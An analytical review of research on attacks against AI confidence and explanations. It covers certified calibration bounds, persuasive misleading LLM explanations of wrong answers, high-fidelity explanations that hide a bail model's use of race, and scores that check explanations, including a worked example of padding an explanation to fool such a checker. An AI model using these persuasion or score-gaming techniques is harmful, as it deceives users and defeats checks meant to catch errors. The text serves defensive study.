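Certified calibration aims to calculate the worst calibration that any attack of a given size could cause. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) does this for two measures. It derives a mathematical bound on the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score is about 0.04 for the clean cat photograph in the first section and 1.69 for the attacked one. For expected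 calibration error, the paper can only approximate the worst case, so the result is weaker than a strict guarantee.

Emde and colleagues also report that training on calibration attacks can improve calibration, which fits the modest gain in Obadinma and colleagues' table.

A model can meet a bound on average calibration error and still make serious mistakes. If 1,000 predictions have a calibration error of 0.05, 50 of them could be wrong with 100% confidence, provided the other 950 were perfectly calibrated. The bound also covers only changes up to the chosen size.

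Certification can also have practical drawbacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested an earlier method that calculates a minimum confidence for a smoothed classifier. Such a classifier averages its output over noisy copies of the image. The minimum was about the same for clean and attacked images, but smoothing affected accuracy. They also consider the method's efficiency a limitation.

*CalCErt* (2026) applies certification to medical images and calculates a separate bound for each confidence bin. The method works on existing models without retraining and covers image changes of limited L2 distance. The paper reports usable bounds across 220 combinations of task, model and type of image change. Separate bounds suit a display better than one overall figure, because a doctor who sees "90%" needs to know how reliable predictions with that score would be under attack. But each bound describes a whole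 group of predictions, so the doctor cannot use it to tell whether someone has altered the scan on the screen.

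## Persuasive explanations attached to wrong answers

A language model often gives reasons for its answer, with or without a confidence score. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, study adversarial explanation attacks, in which someone manipulates these reasons so that people trust a wrong answer. The attacker doesn't change the question or the model's answer. Instead, the attacker might tamper with the prompt template behind a hospital's decision-support tool, fine-tune the model to give misleading reasons, or take over the software that carries the text to the user's screen. Feature squeezing would miss such an attack because the input and the prediction stay the same.

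### Four features of an explanation

Fan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in six subject areas from MMLU, a standard test for language models. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, a question and one of its answer options, and had it write a few sentences to persuade the reader that the option was correct. Each explanation combined four features.

| Feature | Versions |
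|---|---|
| Reasoning | Plain rationale, what-if scenario, deciding factors, analogy or example, step-by-step argument, stated uncertainty, reframing |
| Evidence | General rationale, citations and statistics, equations or proofs (maths and logic questions only) |
| Tone | Neutral, flattering, empathetic |
| Format | Plain text, visual emphasis such as bullet points or emoji |

In one example, the question is what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, and the proposed answer is "upward movement of the epiglottis". The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid that covers the airway, and cites a well-known physiology textbook. Most of the explanation is true, and the lid is a fair comparison, but the answer is wrong because the epiglottis folds down over the airway, not up.

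The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rated their trust in 40 answers, 10 right and 30 wrong, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). For every rating, participants also said whether they based it mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

### The trust miscalibration gap

The study's main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a set of explanation features s, it is

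ΔT(q, s) = mean trust in the wrong answer, explained with s − mean trust in the right answer

A positive gap means that people trust the wrong answer more than the right one.

| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
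| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 |

The last row combines the paper's averages for the six subjects, weighted by number of ratings. It agrees closely with the difference of 0.37 in the paper's own analysis of successive questions.

By Fan and colleagues' own formula, the gap is slightly negative when people relied on the explanation, and too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.253), although their introduction reports a positive gap. Over all ratings the gap is clearly negative, so participants trusted right answers somewhat more than wrong ones. The result is still worrying because people gave the explanation as their reason for about 65% of ratings, and in those cases their trust was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

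However, part of this result comes from how the ratings were sorted. Participants chose their reason after seeing the question. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably cite their own knowledge, which leaves the "explanation" row with mostly questions that people could not judge. In that row, one would expect similar trust in right and wrong answers.

Even people who relied on their own knowledge gave wrong answers an average rating of 4.47, above the midpoint of the scale. Some must have been sure of something false. The wording of the option may also have raised the average, because people who were sure that the answer was wrong might not have picked "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation".

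### Hard questions, unfamiliar subjects and stated uncertainty

Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the difficulty of each question. The averages below follow from the coefficients of the paper's regression.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.68 | 4.97 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

People distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well on easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more (p = 0.009).

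The gap was also positive in business (+0.51) and in biology and medicine (+0.34), but it was below −1 in maths and logic, in social sciences and law, and in politics and history. Fan and colleagues suggest that fact-driven subjects are more vulnerable because explanations in them can sound authoritative. But history is also fact-driven, and it had the most negative gap. A simpler possibility is that participants knew more about history and politics than about medicine.

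Some explanations expressed uncertainty, for example by saying that a recommendation had only 65% confidence. In biology, medicine and the physical sciences, neither this nor any other type of reasoning changed trust much compared with a plain rationale, and none of the ten least persuasive combinations of features included stated uncertainty.

The stated uncertainty was also part of the persuasion. The prompt instructed the language model to assume that the answer it was given was correct and not to check it, so a figure such as 65% did not measure any real uncertainty. Fan and colleagues propose explicit uncertainty as one defence, but it could help only if the figure came from software the attacker does not control.

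Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently across subjects, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy. The two combinations with the largest gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, had both features. Fan and colleagues conclude that these attacks persuade best when they look like expert communication.

Their ranking of individual combinations is weaker evidence than these broad averages. The bottom ten combinations all used equations, which appeared only in maths and logic, where people trusted wrong answers about a point less than right ones anyway. Five of the top ten also used equations. The study has 826 ratings of wrong answers in maths and logic, and 42 combinations include equations, so those combinations received at most about 20 ratings each on average. With so few ratings, chance could easily move a combination's average by 0.8 points.

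The claims about vulnerable groups also need care. People without a degree distinguished right from wrong answers less well (gaps of −0.19 and −0.26) than those with a bachelor's or master's degree (−0.56 and −0.59). Fan and colleagues also list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. But participants who strongly trusted AI at the start distinguished right from wrong answers best of any trust group, with average ratings of 4.61 for wrong answers and 5.78 for right ones. That group provided only 185 ratings, about as many as five people would give.

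### What the comparison leaves out

The gap compares wrong answers with right ones. The formula defines explanations of right answers as having no special framing, but the experiment used the same template to explain both right and wrong answers. The overall result therefore shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with persuasive reasons, not how much the persuasion adds.

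Suppose a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation scored 4.5. If it would have scored 3.5 with a plain explanation, the persuasive wording added a whole point. If it would have scored 4.5 with a plain explanation too, the wording added nothing. The gap would be the same in both cases. The positive gap on hard questions has the same problem, because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and people might have preferred them without any explanation. A group that saw only the answers would have settled this.

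An attack can also succeed without changing the gap between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones. If citations raised trust in both by one point, the gap would stay the same, although more people might act on the wrong answers.

Trust was also self-reported. Participants rated how much they trusted the explanation, but Fan and colleagues interpret the rating as willingness to rely on the answer. A participant could believe a right answer and still give a low rating to a gushing explanation full of emoji. The study did not measure reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer.

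Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than a decent model would have in ordinary use. Someone who distrusted every answer would have been right three quarters of the time. Average trust did fall during the session, but only by about 0.2 points. Users of a service that is usually right would have less reason for suspicion and might trust its occasional wrong answers more than these participants did.

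Fan and colleagues also report that trust dropped to about 2 after people had detected ten attacks in a row. But they count any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. People who give low ratings to everything will produce most of the long runs, and will probably rate the next answer low too. The drop may therefore reflect differences between people more than a loss of trust over time.

### A biased bail model with acceptable reasons

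An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) gave every group the same model and changed only what people saw of it. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime.

The participants were 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first said which facts a model for these decisions should use. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and they most clearly ruled out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted. It was right in 83.28% of test cases.

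Each explanation was a short list of if-then rules that imitated the model. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the model make the same prediction. Rules can have high fidelity without giving the model's real reasons. For example, if everyone of one race in the data lived in one district and nobody else did, rules that mentioned the district instead of race could imitate a race-based model with 100% fidelity. To find misleading explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani's software searched for high-fidelity rules, excluded any that mentioned a prohibited fact, and favored those that mentioned desired facts.

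In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions the wanted facts | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
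| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with wanted facts only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each group had about ten students, but a jump from 9% to 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The jump happened even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations. Adding the wanted facts may have helped a little more, but the groups are too small for us to be sure.

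Expertise helps against a misleading explanation only if the expert can still see something to check. The students' legal knowledge did not protect them because the explanation hid the one thing they objected to. LIME's selected regions may have misled crowd workers in a similar way, by hiding the rest of the photograph. In the MMLU experiment, by contrast, people who knew the subject could check an answer directly.

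Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the remaining six students explore the model with an interactive tool, which could show how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small and the tool's answers were accurate. An attacker who controlled the explanations might control the tool's answers too.

### Scoring the explanation

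Fan and colleagues propose, but do not test, a defence that checks the numbers and citations in an explanation and marks each as verified or unverifiable. The check would have to be thorough, because the textbook in the epiglottis example is real, and confirming only that it exists would make the wrong answer look better.

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Software scores the quality of the model's explanation and shows the user the score. The scores are meant for users who cannot see the image, such as blind people who photograph something and ask what it is.

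In one example, a model has to say what time of day a photograph shows. It answers "noon", but the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest.

The visual fidelity score measures how well the explanation matches the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation's details into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which is 0.50 here.

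The contrastiveness score measures whether the explanation rules out the other options. Software hides any mention of the options in the explanation, then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all the options

The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 and "afternoon" at 0.72, with almost nothing for the other answers, so the score is about 0.57. The clock would settle the question, but the explanation never gives the time on it. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which should warn the user.

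In the user study, people judged whether answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, were correct. They saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image. Half of the 100 answers were wrong. Each condition had 30 participants, who each judged ten answers and could say they were unsure. They gained ten cents for a correct judgement and lost ten for an incorrect one.

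| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers believed | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 29% | 14.0% | 59.1% | 0.5 |
| Random score | 50.7% | 33% | 18.0% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| Combined score | 45.3% | 46% | 8.7% | 70.2% | 1.3 |
| List of confirmed and unconfirmed details | 45.3% | 44% | 11.3% | 68.6% | 1.1 |

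The share of wrong answers rejected follows from the paper's other figures, and d′ treats each rejection as a flag.

The combined score clearly helped. People believed fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones, so they had not just become more suspicious. The random score also cut the share of wrong answers believed, by ten points, but it did not help people tell right from wrong. Reporting only the fall from 60.7% to 45.3% would therefore have exaggerated the value of the combined score's content.

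Results were similar on a set of questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs. Showing the visual fidelity score raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7%, and listing the confirmed and unconfirmed details raised it to 69.1%.

These gains depend partly on having a better model do the checking. On 500 questions from the collection used in the main test, GPT-4o was right 91.0% of the time and LLaVA 69.6%. A user with access to GPT-4o could ask it the question instead. In tests by He and colleagues, a much smaller model produced visual fidelity scores that were about as useful, but they do not report showing people those scores.

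People also seem to pay more attention to the number than to what it means. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 70.2% whether the same combined score was presented as a measure of visual fidelity, contrastiveness or general confidence. As with the confidence scores in the income task, paying attention to the number is useful as long as the number is informative.

### Explanations written to score well

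He and colleagues did not test their scores against an attacker. They tried other models as the checker, but none of the explanations were designed to raise the score.

High visual fidelity does not guarantee a right answer. An expert examined 20 of LLaVA's answers that the test data marked as wrong but whose explanations scored above 0.9. Three were acceptable after all, and the other 17 were real mistakes. The details in those explanations mostly matched the image but did not justify the answer.

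An attacker could produce such explanations deliberately. If the checker confirms two of the four details in the explanation for "noon", visual fidelity is 0.50. Adding six true but irrelevant details, such as the colour of the building, raises it to 0.80. The attacker then adds one false detail, that the clock's hands point to twelve. Fidelity falls to 8/11, or about 0.73, but contrastiveness could rise to nearly 1 because the text now supports only "noon". The combined score for the same wrong answer would rise from 0.29 to about 0.7.

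A stricter rule could reject any explanation that gets an important detail wrong, such as the clock. The software would then have to identify which details matter, which is hard to do without knowing the answer. He and colleagues designed contrastiveness as an indirect measure for this reason. An attacker who could also alter the image might fool the checker about the clock as well.
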